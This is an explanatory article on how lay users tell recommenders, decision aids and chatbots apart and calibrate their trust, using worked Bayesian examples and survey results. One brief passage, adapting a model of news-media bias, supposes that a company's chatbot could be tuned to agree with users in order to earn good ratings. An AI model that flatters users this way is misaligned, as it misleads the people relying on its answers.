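# How lay users tell recommender systems, decision-support tools and generative AI apart, and how well they calibrate their trust in each

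## Three kinds of AI system and what calibrated trust means

People without technical training encounter artificial intelligence as a video feed, a credit score on a bank employee's screen or a chatbot that writes answers. Researchers study whether these lay users recognise which kind of system they are dealing with, and whether they trust it about as much as its reliability warrants. Lay users include people who never use a system but are affected by its output, such as loan applicants.

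A recommender system selects or ranks existing items, such as videos, products or posts. A decision-support tool gives a prediction, score or assessment to inform a decision that a person makes. Generative AI produces new text, images or other content in reply to a request. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) similarly sort AI outputs into predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. They add that a recommendation becomes a decision when it takes effect automatically, so a tool counts as decision support only if a person still makes the decision.

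### From past behaviour to a ranking

Suppose a woman on TikTok watches two videos about baking bread to the end and swipes past a football clip. According to TikTok's undated *Introduction to the TikTok recommendation system*, the system records what she watched, finished, liked or skipped. It also uses other people's behaviour. If another user engaged with the same two bread videos and with a third, the system may predict that she will engage with the third as well. It retrieves a large pool of eligible videos, estimates how likely she is to like, share, comment on or skip each one, and combines those estimates into a score that it uses to rank the videos. It also swaps out some videos that are too similar, for instance because they use the same sound, and applies fixed rules, such as making room for creators from her region.

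The combining step is simple arithmetic. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced it through the code that the social network X released in 2025. For each of some 1,700 candidate posts, a model predicts the probability of 15 kinds of engagement, such as a like, a reply or a repost, and the base score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

Each p is a predicted probability and each w is a weight that the company sets. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that the weight of a reply fell from 13.5 to 5.0 in the figures that X published in August 2026. A post with a 10% chance of drawing a reply therefore gains 0.5 points from that chance, down from 1.35.

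No term in the sum measures whether a post is true, and the list has no correct order to compare it with, so "error" has an unusual meaning in a recommender. A recommendation can be unwanted, or it can serve the seller better than the viewer. TikTok presents a higher score as a closer match to the user's preferences. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe a large Chinese short-video app that sets the weights according to its business goals. The app earns money from advertising, virtual gifts to live-streamers and commissions on products that creators sell in their videos. Both descriptions may fit the same formula much of the time, since people tend to engage with what they like. But a video that keeps someone awake or sells her something she did not need can serve the business without matching her preferences.

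Only the user can judge whether a video is unwanted, and she usually knows within seconds, but getting rid of the topic takes longer. In *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran test accounts on TikTok and found that marking a video "Not interested" was the most effective explicit way to signal disinterest, but that the option is hard to find in the app. Once the accounts stopped signalling disinterest, the topic came to dominate many of their feeds again.

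Commercial influence is much harder for users to see. Luo and colleagues analyse a field experiment in which an app added a small constant to the scores of certain celebrity videos for randomly chosen users between one and five in the morning. This lifted some of the videos over the threshold for the feed, but viewers could not tell from a video that its score had been raised. The videos told people to go to bed, yet late-night use rose by 14.75%, which the researchers attribute to the system learning from the responses that these users liked celebrity content. Bekavac and Mayer report that X's 2023 code multiplied the scores of accounts with a blue badge, which anyone can buy, by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Outsiders know those numbers because X published the code. Users also cannot easily notice the good videos that a system ranked too low to show.

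### From a case to a score

A man applies for a loan, and a bank employee consults an AI system's assessment of his credit before deciding. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) uses this case as an example of a partly automated decision. Roughly speaking, developers use old loans with known outcomes to fit a statistical model that estimates how facts about borrowers were associated with default. The simplest such model adds up weighted facts and converts the sum into a probability. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which works with records from the online lender LendingClub, uses the amount requested, the ratio of debt to income, a credit rating, years of employment, the state, part of the postcode and the purpose of the loan. Given the same kinds of facts about a new applicant, the model returns, say, a 12% probability of default, and the employee decides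 how to use it.

The 12% score describes many people with the same recorded facts, and it is accurate if about 12 in 100 of them default. If the man defaults, that alone doesn't show the score was wrong. But it can still be wrong about him, because his file may list an old debt he has paid off or confuse him with someone of the same name. The form may also have no field for the fact that matters most, such as a better job starting on Monday.

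Both the employee and the applicant may struggle to spot such a mistake. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) distinguishes the decision maker, who receives the score, from the decision subject, whom the score describes. The employee sees the tool's output but knows little about the applicant beyond the file. The applicant knows his own circumstances but may never see the score or learn that it exists. He does not choose whether to follow the output and can at most contest the decision. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues, with some justification, that research on these tools usually focuses on the professionals who operate them and neglects the people being judged.

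The error does not always become apparent later either. A bank learns after months or years that a borrower cannot repay, but it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. In the LendingClub records for 2012, 53,367 applications led to loans, of which 8,644 ended in default. The other 337,277 applicants, about 86% of the total, got no loan, so they have no repayment record. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same gap in bail decisions, where a court that detains a defendant before trial cannot observe what he would have done if released. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. It also makes any accuracy figure that a tool's makers might quote less reliable, because tests on approved applicants misstate how well the tool performs on everyone who applies. A user who wants to match her trust to such a tool's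 reliability may therefore find that nobody has an accurate measure of it.

### From a request to an answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the last bus leaves her village on a Sunday. The chatbot's language model has learned from a vast body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given her question, the model computes a probability for each possible first token of the reply. The software picks one, usually from among the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and runs the model on the result, repeating this until the answer is complete. Once the reply reads "The last bus leaves at", a time of day is the likely continuation, whether or not the training text contained the village's timetable.

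Many chatbots can also search the web. The software sends a query to a search engine and adds passages from the retrieved pages to the text that the model continues, still token by token. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) separate models that answer from their own parameters from models that can use outside sources. They find that without outside sources, even leading models still make up answers to simple factual questions about obscure subjects. A village timetable is a fair example of such a subject. Searching helps because the timetable is probably online, but it can also introduce new errors, since the page may be out of date or the model may combine details from two routes.

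A chatbot's answer can be false or unsupported, and the two are easy to confuse. A bus departure time is false if the bus leaves at another time, and unsupported if the page the chatbot cites does not contain it. An unsupported claim may still be true. Yona and colleagues use "hallucination" only for confident errors, meaning wrong information given without a suitable warning. Fluent wording does little to help readers spot false claims, because the same process writes true and false sentences.

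The woman can discover the mistake in a minute by checking the bus company's website, or at the stop on Sunday night. If she had asked out of curiosity, she might never discover it. Omissions are harder to detect. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of AI in legal work, Williams (2026) points out that a lawyer can check an invented court case against a database, but has to redo the research to find a precedent the draft leaves out. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) deleted a key step from AI-written plans for events such as a camping trip, and participants who relied on the plans tended not to notice it was missing.

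### When one page does several jobs

Many products are hybrid systems, which combine two or more of these functions. The most familiar example is a modern search page. When the same woman types her bus question into a search engine, she gets a ranked list of links, with a paragraph above them that answers the question in prose. A recommender produces the list. TikTok (2023), explaining its own technology, names search engines among the services that recommendation systems power. The paragraph is generative. If the top link leads to a taxi firm, the ranking favours a seller or doesn't match what she wanted, and she can see from the link that it is a poor result, but she can't tell that the paragraph gives the wrong time without opening a page. The list and the paragraph nevertheless appear under the same logo and in the same typeface.

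The three kinds also overlap in their internal workings, which users cannot observe. X's 2025 code lets Grok, the company's language model, attach labels such as "spam" to posts, and filters can then remove posts based on those labels, although this layer is switched off by default in the released code. X's 2026 ranker is a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. The European Commission concedes that generated content is technically a sequence of predictions. The three kinds are therefore best told apart by their output (a selection, an assessment or a new piece of content), since their internal workings hardly distinguish them.

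### Trust, reliance, calibration and discrimination

The standard vocabulary for how people deal with imperfect machines comes from *Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See published in *Human Factors* in 2004, when the machines in question were mostly autopilots and industrial controllers. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. Reliance is behaviour, whether the person follows, checks or rejects the system's output. Beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes the person's intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Often they do not, as when an operator trusts a system but lacks the time to switch it on. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that people may also have to rely on a system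 they distrust. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what people did.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability "overtrust" and trust that falls short of it "distrust". Their examples are a cruise ship crew who let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours before it ran aground, and paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. The corresponding errors of behaviour are overreliance (following wrong outputs) and underreliance (rejecting right ones).

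Besides the overall level of trust, Lee and See consider whether trust responds to differences in capability, which they call resolution. Someone who trusts a tool that is right half the time about as much as one that is nearly always right has poor resolution. Lee and See also consider functional specificity, which is high when a person's trust follows the capabilities of particular functions and modes, and low when it follows those of the system as a whole. On the search page, years of finding useful links may have led lay users to trust the ranking a good deal, but that record is no evidence about the written paragraph. Trust should also follow changes over time, which they call temporal specificity. For example, it should change when a chatbot that usually searches the web answers without doing so.

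People can base their trust on a system's performance (what it has done so far), its process (how it works) or its purpose (why someone built it). Lee and See observe that people infer one from another, and that trust based on only one of them can be fragile. Lay users lack different information about each kind of AI. A viewer has long experience of her recommender feed's performance but mostly has to guess its purpose. A chatbot user sees many answers but finds out whether they are true for only a few. A loan applicant assessed with a decision-support tool may have no information about its performance, process or purpose.

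Discrimination here means the ability to tell a system's correct outputs from its incorrect ones, and it is easily confused with calibration. Suppose a user expects 80% accuracy from a chatbot, and it answers 80 of his 100 questions correctly. He is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which 20 answers are wrong. If he follows every answer, he accepts all 20 errors. If he follows 80 at random and rejects the rest, he will on average accept 16 wrong answers and reject 16 right ones. If he has time to check 20 answers and picks them at random, he will catch about four errors, while a user with perfect discrimination would catch all 20.

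A second user has the opposite combination of perfect discrimination and poor calibration. She believes the chatbot is right only half the time, which is far too low, but she doubts every wrong answer more than any right one. If she rejects the 50 answers she doubts most, she avoids all 20 errors but loses 30 good answers.

Yona and colleagues make the same distinction for confidence scores extracted from a language model. If a model is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.6, its scores are perfectly calibrated but can't separate right answers from wrong ones. They also simulated a more realistic model with a 25% error rate, whose confidence was well calibrated but only moderately good at separating the two. To bring its errors down to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct ones. A lay user who accepts only the answers that look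 safe faces a similar tradeoff between avoiding errors and losing correct answers, usually without a confidence score to go by.

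## What an unexpected output should tell the user

When an output surprises a user, either the system or her expectation is wrong. She can weigh these possibilities with Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence. The rule uses the system's error rates and how likely she thought the output's claim was beforehand to calculate how likely she should think it is now.

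### One warning, two starting points

A man gets a message from his landlord with new bank details for the rent. His banking app includes a decision-support tool that flags suspected scams. The tool classifies 90% of scams and 90% of genuine payments correctly, and it flags his rent payment.

If he had put the chance of a scam at 20%, he can picture 1,000 such payments. The tool flags 180 of the 200 scams, but also 80 of the 800 genuine payments. Of the 260 flagged payments, 180 are scams, so the chance of a scam is now about 69%. If the landlord had already mentioned a new account, he might have started at 2%. Then the tool flags 18 of 20 scams along with 98 of 980 genuine payments, and the chance is 18 in 116, or about 16%. In general:

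chance now = r × p ÷ (r × p + (1 − r) × (1 − p))

Here p is the probability the user gave the claim beforehand, and r is the tool's accuracy. A tool that is right 90% of the time can therefore be wrong about most of the warnings that a well-informed user finds very surprising. Even so, given the warning, a scam is eight times as likely as he first thought.

The formula makes two assumptions that often fail. The first is that the tool is equally accurate on scams and on genuine payments. If it catches 90% of scams but flags 30% of genuine payments, the man who started at 20% should raise his estimate only to 43%. The second is that the tool's errors are unrelated to the reasons behind his own estimate. If he is suspicious because the bank details are new, and the tool flags the payment for the same reason, the formula counts that evidence twice.

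### When the user is unsure of the tool as well

Few users have an accuracy figure to put into the formula. Suppose the man thinks the tool is equally likely to be a good one, with 95% accuracy, or a poor one, with 60%. It flags a payment that he thought 10% likely to be a scam. Out of 100 such payments, a good tool would flag 14 on average, of which 9.5 are scams. A poor tool would flag 42, of which 6 are scams. Averaging the two gives 28 flags and 7.75 scams, so the flag raises the chance of a scam from 10% to about 28%. It also lowers the chance that he has the good tool from 50% to 25%, because a poor tool is three times as likely to flag such a payment.

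After an unexpected output, the user should believe the claim more than he did before and trust the tool less. *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* (McGrew, 2025) describes the same double effect with human witnesses. When a trusted friend reports something implausible, you may wonder if he is joking and still think it might be true. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which ordinary people lowered their opinion of a source after it made an unexpected claim.

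This reasoning is sound only if the man's own estimates are good. If he is too trusting, half of the payments he considers 10% likely to be scams might really be scams. A 95% accurate tool would then flag about half of them. He expects a good tool to flag 14% and a poor one 42%, so he takes the many flags as a sign of a poor tool. After ten such payments, five of them flagged, his estimate of the chance that the tool is good falls from 50% to about 3%, and he discards an excellent tool because its correct warnings contradict his estimates.

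He can avoid this mistake by checking whether the tool was right. If he phones the landlord and learns that the flagged message was a scam, the chance that he has the good tool becomes 61%, whereas the surprise alone would have lowered it to 25%. If the message was genuine, the chance drops to 11%. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) compares these two ways of judging a source, which it calls outcome-based and expectation-based updating.

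Philosophers have built formal models of expectation-based trust revision. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares two of them. In Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's model, a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random. Erik Olsson's model also allows every degree in between, as well as sources that are systematically wrong. In the simulations, an artificial user received ten reports on a single claim and revised its trust in the source after each one. It ended up about as accurate as a user whose trust never changed. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) adds that the revising user did slightly worse with a very reliable source. When the simulated users started out nearly certain, they almost ignored the reports. These results concern repeated reports on one question, where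 a user's belief and her trust influence each other. Someone who asks a tool many separate questions is in a better position, provided her expectations are reasonable.

Suppliers can also exploit people's habit of trusting sources that agree with them. In *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006), news firms slant their reports towards what customers already believe, because customers take agreement as a sign of quality. This can leave everyone worse off, including the firms. The model is about news media, but a company whose chatbot earns good ratings for agreeing with people would have a similar incentive. Gentzkow and Shapiro predict that firms will slant their reports less when customers get independent evidence of the truth.

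### Recommenders: is the item worth trying?

A viewer can judge an unexpected recommendation by comparing what she stands to gain and lose by trying it, since a recommended video is neither true nor false. Suppose her feed of bread videos offers one about beekeeping, and she thinks there is a 10% chance she'll enjoy it. She gains five minutes of pleasure if she enjoys it and loses ten seconds if she doesn't. The expected gain is 30 seconds and the expected loss is 9, so she should try it even though she probably won't like it. A recommender that never surprised her would mostly show her videos she could have found herself.

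The user can also ask why the item appeared. The reason may be something she watched to the end, the habits of people who watch the same videos, or a payment. McGrew's example of a witness with a stake in the outcome shows how much the payment matters. A woman announces the winner of a lottery with 100 tickets, and her brother, who holds ticket 1, has threatened her. She tells the truth about 75% of the time, but when ticket 1 has lost and she names the wrong ticket, she names ticket 1 in 40% of cases. If she announces ticket 1, the chance that she is telling the truth falls to 8%. If she announces ticket 2, it rises to 83%.

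A product in a viewer's feed is weak evidence of her tastes if the app earns a commission on it. When a shop ranks a cheap item above more profitable ones, that is stronger evidence that the item suits her. How much stronger depends on how biased the ranking is, and viewers often cannot see which items the company benefits from promoting. Unlike checking a loan score or a bus time, trying a recommended item can also change what she is shown next. If she watches a beekeeping video for ten seconds out of curiosity, the feed may count that as interest and show her more of them.

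### Decision aids: what information does the tool have, and what does it lack?

A bank employee expects an applicant with a steady salary to be a safe borrower, but the tool puts his chance of default at 40%. Unlike a scam flag, this percentage already accounts for how common default is. If the score is well calibrated, she should start from 40% and adjust it only for facts the tool lacks.

When a decision-support tool rates a loan applicant as riskier than the loan officer expected, it may have information that she does not, such as the outcomes of thousands of earlier loans or an old debt in a credit record she hasn't read. The applicant's steady salary is no reason to lower the score if the model already includes it. But if he starts a better job on Monday and the form has no field for that, she has a good reason to lower it. If the tool puts his risk of default at 40%, the odds are 2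 to 3. If a job change like his halves those odds, they become 1 to 3, or 25%. She has to estimate the size of that effect herself, so she can easily lower the score too much.

She should also consider whether the applicant resembles the people in the tool's data. McGrew notes that a witness's track record carries over only to relevantly similar cases, and that similarity is always hard to judge. A model built on salaried borrowers may predict poorly for a self-employed translator who is paid twice a year, or for someone the bank would previously have refused.

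The employee's memory of when the tool was right or wrong is a weak basis for trust, since she sees few outcomes and sees them late. Merdes and colleagues point out that people who use a medical test depend on the extensive testing it went through before it reached the market, and don't expect to learn its reliability from their own experience. The employee needs similar tests of the loan tool on applicants like hers.

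The applicant can't judge the model, but if he can get hold of his file, he should look for wrong or missing facts.

### Generative AI: can the user trace the claim?

A woman asks a chatbot when the last Sunday bus leaves, and it answers 21:47. She would have thought that exact minute very unlikely, but no more so than 21:46. McGrew distinguishes claims that are improbable only because they are specific from claims of an improbable kind. Suppose an announcer who is right 75% of the time names the winner of a lottery with 100 tickets. The chance that the named ticket won rises from 1% to 75%, and the announcer loses no credibility. Similarly, if the woman expected a bus at around ten, 21:47 gives her no reason to doubt the chatbot. An answer of 03:10 should make her doubt it, because village buses rarely run at that hour.

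A chatbot's mistakes tend to be unsurprising, because a language model writes likely continuations. A lack of surprise is therefore weak evidence that an answer is true.

A better test is whether she can trace the claim to a source independent of the chatbot. Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025) explain in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* that training does not preserve a link from an answer to its sources, so users have to do the checking. If the chatbot has searched the web and cites a page, she can open it and see whether it lists the time and whether the timetable is current. In Penn State News' *Q&A* on ChatGPT, the media researcher S. Shyam Sundar advises people to compare specific answers with a source that does not use a language model.

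Asking the chatbot again is easier, and if the second answer is 22:15, at least one of the two is wrong. But if the chatbot repeats 21:47, the agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time and always repeats its right answers, but also repeats half of its wrong answers every time. Out of 100 questions, it gives 80 right answers and 10 wrong ones that it always repeats, and asking again can't distinguish between them. However often she asks, agreement can raise the chance that the answer is right only to 80 in 90, or about 89%.

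Stubborn errors are common. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) gave language models each test problem eight times. On one set of mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the same small model matched 38% of the time, rising to 51% when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. The rate rose with reasoning in all ten such comparisons. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and taking the most common of the eight answers still improved accuracy a little. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan et al., 2025) found that stubborn errors did not become rarer in larger models and sometimes became more frequent.

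A model can give the same answer repeatedly and still be wrong. In Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, an older OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions on which its repeated answers largely agreed. The questions were multiple-choice, and part of the agreement came from the position of the options, so the figure may not carry over to open questions. Rewording the question may not help much, since Ding found that confident errors often recurred across different prompts. In an exploratory check, they also recurred across models from different companies, so a second chatbot is only a partly independent source.

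Agreement is much stronger evidence when the sources are independent. If two announcers in McGrew's lottery, each right 75% of the time, name the same ticket without knowing of each other, the chance that it won is about 99.9%, because two announcers who both err will rarely pick the same wrong ticket out of 99. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, use the phrase "too odd not to be true" for a related pattern, in which an implausible report from several independent witnesses can deserve more confidence than a plausible one. Eight answers from one chatbot are not independent in this way.

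### When checking is worth the cost

Users can't check everything, and checking a text often costs more than producing it. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), checking an article with an automated fact-checker cost about 17 US cents, while writing it with a leading language model cost just over one cent. Users therefore need a rule for choosing what to check.

Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, L the loss if she acts on it and it is wrong, and c the cost of a check. If she acts without checking, she loses p × L on average. If she checks first and the check is perfect, she pays c and avoids that loss. She should therefore check when

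p × L > c

A check that catches only a share d of the errors is worth making when d × p × L > c, where p is the probability of an error, L is the loss it would cause, and c is the time and effort the check takes. If the result could not change what the user does, d is effectively zero and the check is a waste of time.

The table applies the rule to one unexpected output of each kind, with invented but plausible figures.

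| Unexpected output | Chance of error | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Cost of checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A feed recommends a €60 box for proving bread dough | 60% that she won't use it | €40 after resale | €24 | €3 of her time to read reviews elsewhere |
| A loan tool gives a salaried applicant a 40% chance of default | 5% that a wrong or missing fact explains the score | €1,000 in lost profit if the bank refuses a good borrower | €50 | €15 for a phone call |
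| A chatbot gives 23:40 for the last bus, much later than expected | 20% | €40 for a taxi | €8 | €0.50 to open the bus company's website |

All three are worth checking. For the bus, checking is worthwhile unless the chance of error is below 1.25% (€0.50 divided by €40). If she only asked out of curiosity, she would lose almost nothing from a wrong answer, so she can leave it unchecked.

The simple rule assumes that the user will act on the output unless a check stops her, but she can also ignore it. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an easily obtained confidence score is well calibrated, the best policy has two thresholds. The user should reject the output if the score is below the lower threshold, accept it if the score is above the upper one, and run a more reliable check if the score is in between.

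The man with the flagged rent payment can use his own costs to work out when to phone his landlord. Sending the money to a scammer costs him €900, wrongly refusing to pay costs a €30 late fee, and phoning takes time worth €3 to him. He should phone if the chance that the request is genuine is between 10% (3 ÷ 30) and about 99.7% (1 − 3 ÷ 900). After the flag, that chance was 31% if he had started out suspicious and 84% if he had heard about the new account. Both figures are within the range, so he should phone in either case.

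### Should the kind of system matter at all?

The rule does not include the kind of system, so one could conclude that users need to ask only what is at stake and how easily they can check, not whether they face a recommender, a decision aid or generative AI. Stakes vary widely within each kind. The same feed can waste ten seconds of someone's time on a dull video or lead her to spend €40 on a box she never uses, and a bus time from a chatbot matters only to someone who plans to catch the bus. On a hybrid page, the user may not know which kind of system produced what she is reading.

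*PA-User* (2026) simulates a reader who comes close to this view. She accepts, verifies or discards each item, depending partly on how much effort she has left and partly on the stakes of the subject, which are 0.95 for medicine and 0.20 for simple explanations of everyday topics. With all stakes at zero, she accepts everything. But her choice also depends on how far she trusts the item, which varies with the subject and with whether she thinks AI wrote it. High stakes alone do not justify checking an output that is almost certainly right.

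The main argument for considering the kind of system is that users need this information to estimate p and d. Suppose a household is about to spend €6,000 on a heating system and has half an hour for checks. A shopping site ranks one model first, an online calculator estimates that it will save €400 a year, and a chatbot mentions a government grant for it. The stakes and the time available are the same for all three outputs, but the useful checks are different. The household should find out whether the manufacturer paid for the ranking, whether the calculator used the right floor area and fuel price, and whether the grant appears on the government's website. If the grant were invented, half an hour spent looking for sponsorship would not expose it, so d would be zero for that check.

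The kind of system is only a rough guide to how often its outputs are wrong. A chatbot may be nearly always right about capital cities but often wrong about village bus times, so the type of question can matter more than the label "generative AI". Evidence about the particular answer, such as a link to the current timetable, should override the label.

A defender of the stakes-only view could reply that the household only has to look at the output, since a ranking, an estimate and a factual claim each suggest their own check. That is largely true, but it concedes most of the disagreement, because the output is also the best way to tell the three kinds of system apart. The stakes and the effort of checking can settle how much to check, but the kind of output helps decide what to check. Someone who mistakes a written answer for a search result may know that the decision is important and still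 check the wrong thing.

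## What surveys and knowledge tests show about recognition and stated trust

Population surveys provide the broadest evidence on whether lay users recognise AI and how far they say they trust it. Most surveys cover "AI" as a whole or single uses such as cancer screening. Their questions seldom distinguish between recommender systems, decision-support tools and generative AI, so researchers have to infer what people know about the differences from answers to other questions.

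### What people count as AI

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked 5,119 American adults for the first type of AI that came to mind. About three in ten named chatbots in general or a particular brand (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026). In the full results (Pew Research Center, 2026), the next most common answers were robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%), and generative AI or language models (6%). If the image and video answers refer to AI-generated content, generative AI accounts for about 42% of first associations.

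Pew's coders sorted the answers into 20 named categories, none of which covers recommender systems or decision-support tools. Search engines (3%), social media (2%) and medical care (1%) come closest, but someone who answered "social media" could have meant the ranking of a feed or the fake videos in it. Pew may also have filed a few answers about recommendations or credit scores under "other" (16%).

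Asking people what they first associate with AI is a weak test of recognition, since someone who says "ChatGPT" may also know that a shopping site uses AI. Pew had tested recognition more directly in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, by giving 11,004 adults six multiple-choice questions (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023, *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*). Each question listed four things, only one of which used AI, and also offered "not sure". For music, the choices were a playlist recommendation, shuffle play, a Bluetooth connection and a wireless internet connection.

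On the playlist question, 57% correctly chose the recommendation. For online shopping, 64% picked product recommendations, and for customer service, 65% picked a chatbot. Only 51% knew that a spam filter uses AI, and 30% got all six questions right. Among adults under 30, 65% recognised the playlist recommendation, compared with 39% of those aged 65 or over. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 53% got all six right, compared with 14% of those who had not gone beyond high school.

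Americans recognised shopping recommendations as AI about as often as chatbots when the quiz offered them as answers, although hardly anyone mentions recommendations unprompted. The results may slightly overstate what people know, because someone who knows only that AI is something sophisticated could rule out wrong answers such as ordinary thermometers and a page of frequently asked questions.

Gallup (2025) and Telescope, an organisation that promotes responsible technology, asked 3,975 US adults in late 2024 whether they had used an AI-enabled product in the past seven days, and 36% said yes. When asked about six common products (voice assistants, navigation, weather forecasts, social media, streaming and online shopping), 99% said they had used at least one that week. Maese's *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* concludes that 64% of Americans don't realise they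 use AI-enabled products.

That 64% combines the 50% who answered "no" with the 14% who were not sure, and being unsure is not a denial. Gallup also did not report asking which of the six products people believed to contain AI. Someone who opens a streaming service and types in a film's title has used a product that contains a recommender without using the recommender, so answering "no" is defensible. Still, half of those who said "no" had used five or six of the products that week, and 35% had used a voice assistant such as Alexa or Siri. Many people evidently overlook AI in familiar products, but the survey doesn't show how many.

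Small changes in a question's wording change these figures substantially. Pew asked in February 2026 how often people "interact with" AI, and 51% said about once a day or more. YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans in April how often they "use" AI "tools", and 18% said daily. The samples differ, but hardly by enough to explain the 33-point gap. Respondents probably took a "tool" to be something they open on purpose, which excludes most of what a feed does. YouGov's question named recommendation systems as an example, alongside chatbots, voice assistants and agents. But 81% of Gallup's respondents had used social media within a week, so the 18% figure suggests that few people counted their feeds.

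People also disagree about whether chatbots are AI. Gustafson, Goldberg and colleagues (2024), in *How Americans View AI Tools*, surveyed 1,527 US adults in November 2023 and found that only six in ten called chatbots, virtual assistants and talking humanoid robots examples of AI. They suspect that people reserve the term for whatever machines can't do yet. If so, when people don't call a system AI, it may be more because of how they use the term than because of what they know about the system.

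When a search page shows an AI-generated paragraph above a ranked list of results, the difficulty is noticing that AI wrote the paragraph. Pew asked whether people ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and 60% said yes, 30% said no and 10% were not sure. Some of the 30% may have read a summary and mistaken it for an extract from a website, but only records of what they saw on the page could show whether they did.

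### What people think a chatbot is doing

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the firm Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults on how AI works. According to *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a reanalysis of their public data, 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text. Far fewer could say how. When the poll asked what an AI system does when it responds to a prompt, the answers split as follows:

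| Answer | Share choosing it |
| --- | --- |
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guesses which words should come next, from patterns it learned (correct) | 28% |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passes on what a human in the background writes | 6% |

Experience with chatbots made no visible difference. Among regular users, 27% chose the right answer and 44% chose the database. Any differences from non-users are within the poll's margin of error, which is about three points for the whole sample and larger for subgroups. This is not very surprising, because a chatbot's reply looks the same on the screen whether software retrieved it or composed it.

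Beliefs about training are a little more accurate. The poll found that 39% thought AI systems learn to write by reading huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers wrote down rules for writing and 23% thought people typed in answers to millions of questions. About half, 51%, knew that "hallucination" means that the AI makes things up, while 21% took the word literally and thought the AI forms images in its mind, and 18% thought that too many questions had overwhelmed it. This question partly tests vocabulary, since someone can know that chatbots make things up without knowing the word for it. YouGov's question about what the letters LLM (large language model) stand for also partly tests vocabulary; 34% of Americans, and 41% of daily users, know the answer.

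The poll does not show how firmly people hold the database belief. The four shares in the table add up to 100%, so either the poll offered no "not sure" option or the analysis left out the people who chose it. In Pew's quiz, 20% to 27% chose "not sure" on each question, and 48% did when YouGov asked about "LLM". Some of the 45% who chose the database had presumably never thought about the matter and picked what sounded reasonable. But the answers were not random, since more people chose the database than the human in the background. Interviews can better show whether people reason from such a belief in daily life.

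People who believe that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database or follows a script expect the wrong kind of failure. A database entry can be outdated or missing, but a database does not make up entries. If a woman asks for the last Sunday bus and thinks the chatbot looked it up, she will read "21:47" as copied from a timetable and worry only about whether the timetable is current. If she thinks the chatbot follows a script, she may assume that an employee wrote and checked the answer. Neither belief would lead her to suspect that the chatbot made up the time.

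*How do people think AI works?* argues that believing AI looks up answers in a database is likely to produce unwarranted trust. This is plausible, but the reanalysis doesn't compare the trust of people who hold this belief with that of people who don't. Trust may also depend on experience. Someone who imagines a database may still check the answers because she has found errors in databases before, while someone who understands next-word prediction may follow every answer because the answers have usually been right.

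The belief that chatbots look things up is also partly true of those that search the web. A user who has watched one list its sources has some reason to say so, even though the model still composes the reply. It would be fairer to ask users separately whether the system consulted a source and whether it copied the answer from one.

In none of the surveys described here did people sort systems into recommenders, decision-support tools and generative AI. In Pew's quiz and the poll by Gustafson and colleagues, they were asked whether something is AI, which a person can answer correctly for a playlist, a spam filter and a chatbot without knowing that the three do different things. The Searchlight question comes closest. The 45% who chose the database in effect grouped a generative system with retrieval systems, because looking up a stored answer means selecting something that already exists,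 as a search engine does when it ranks pages. Nobody seems to have asked similar questions about a feed or a credit score, such as whether a percentage on a loan officer's screen is a fact from the applicant's file or an estimate from other people's loans.

A proper sorting question would not be hard to write. It could show people a search page, a loan assessment and a chatbot's reply. For each part, it could ask whether the system selected something that already existed, estimated something or wrote something new. People who don't know the technical terms could answer it.

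### Self-rated and tested knowledge

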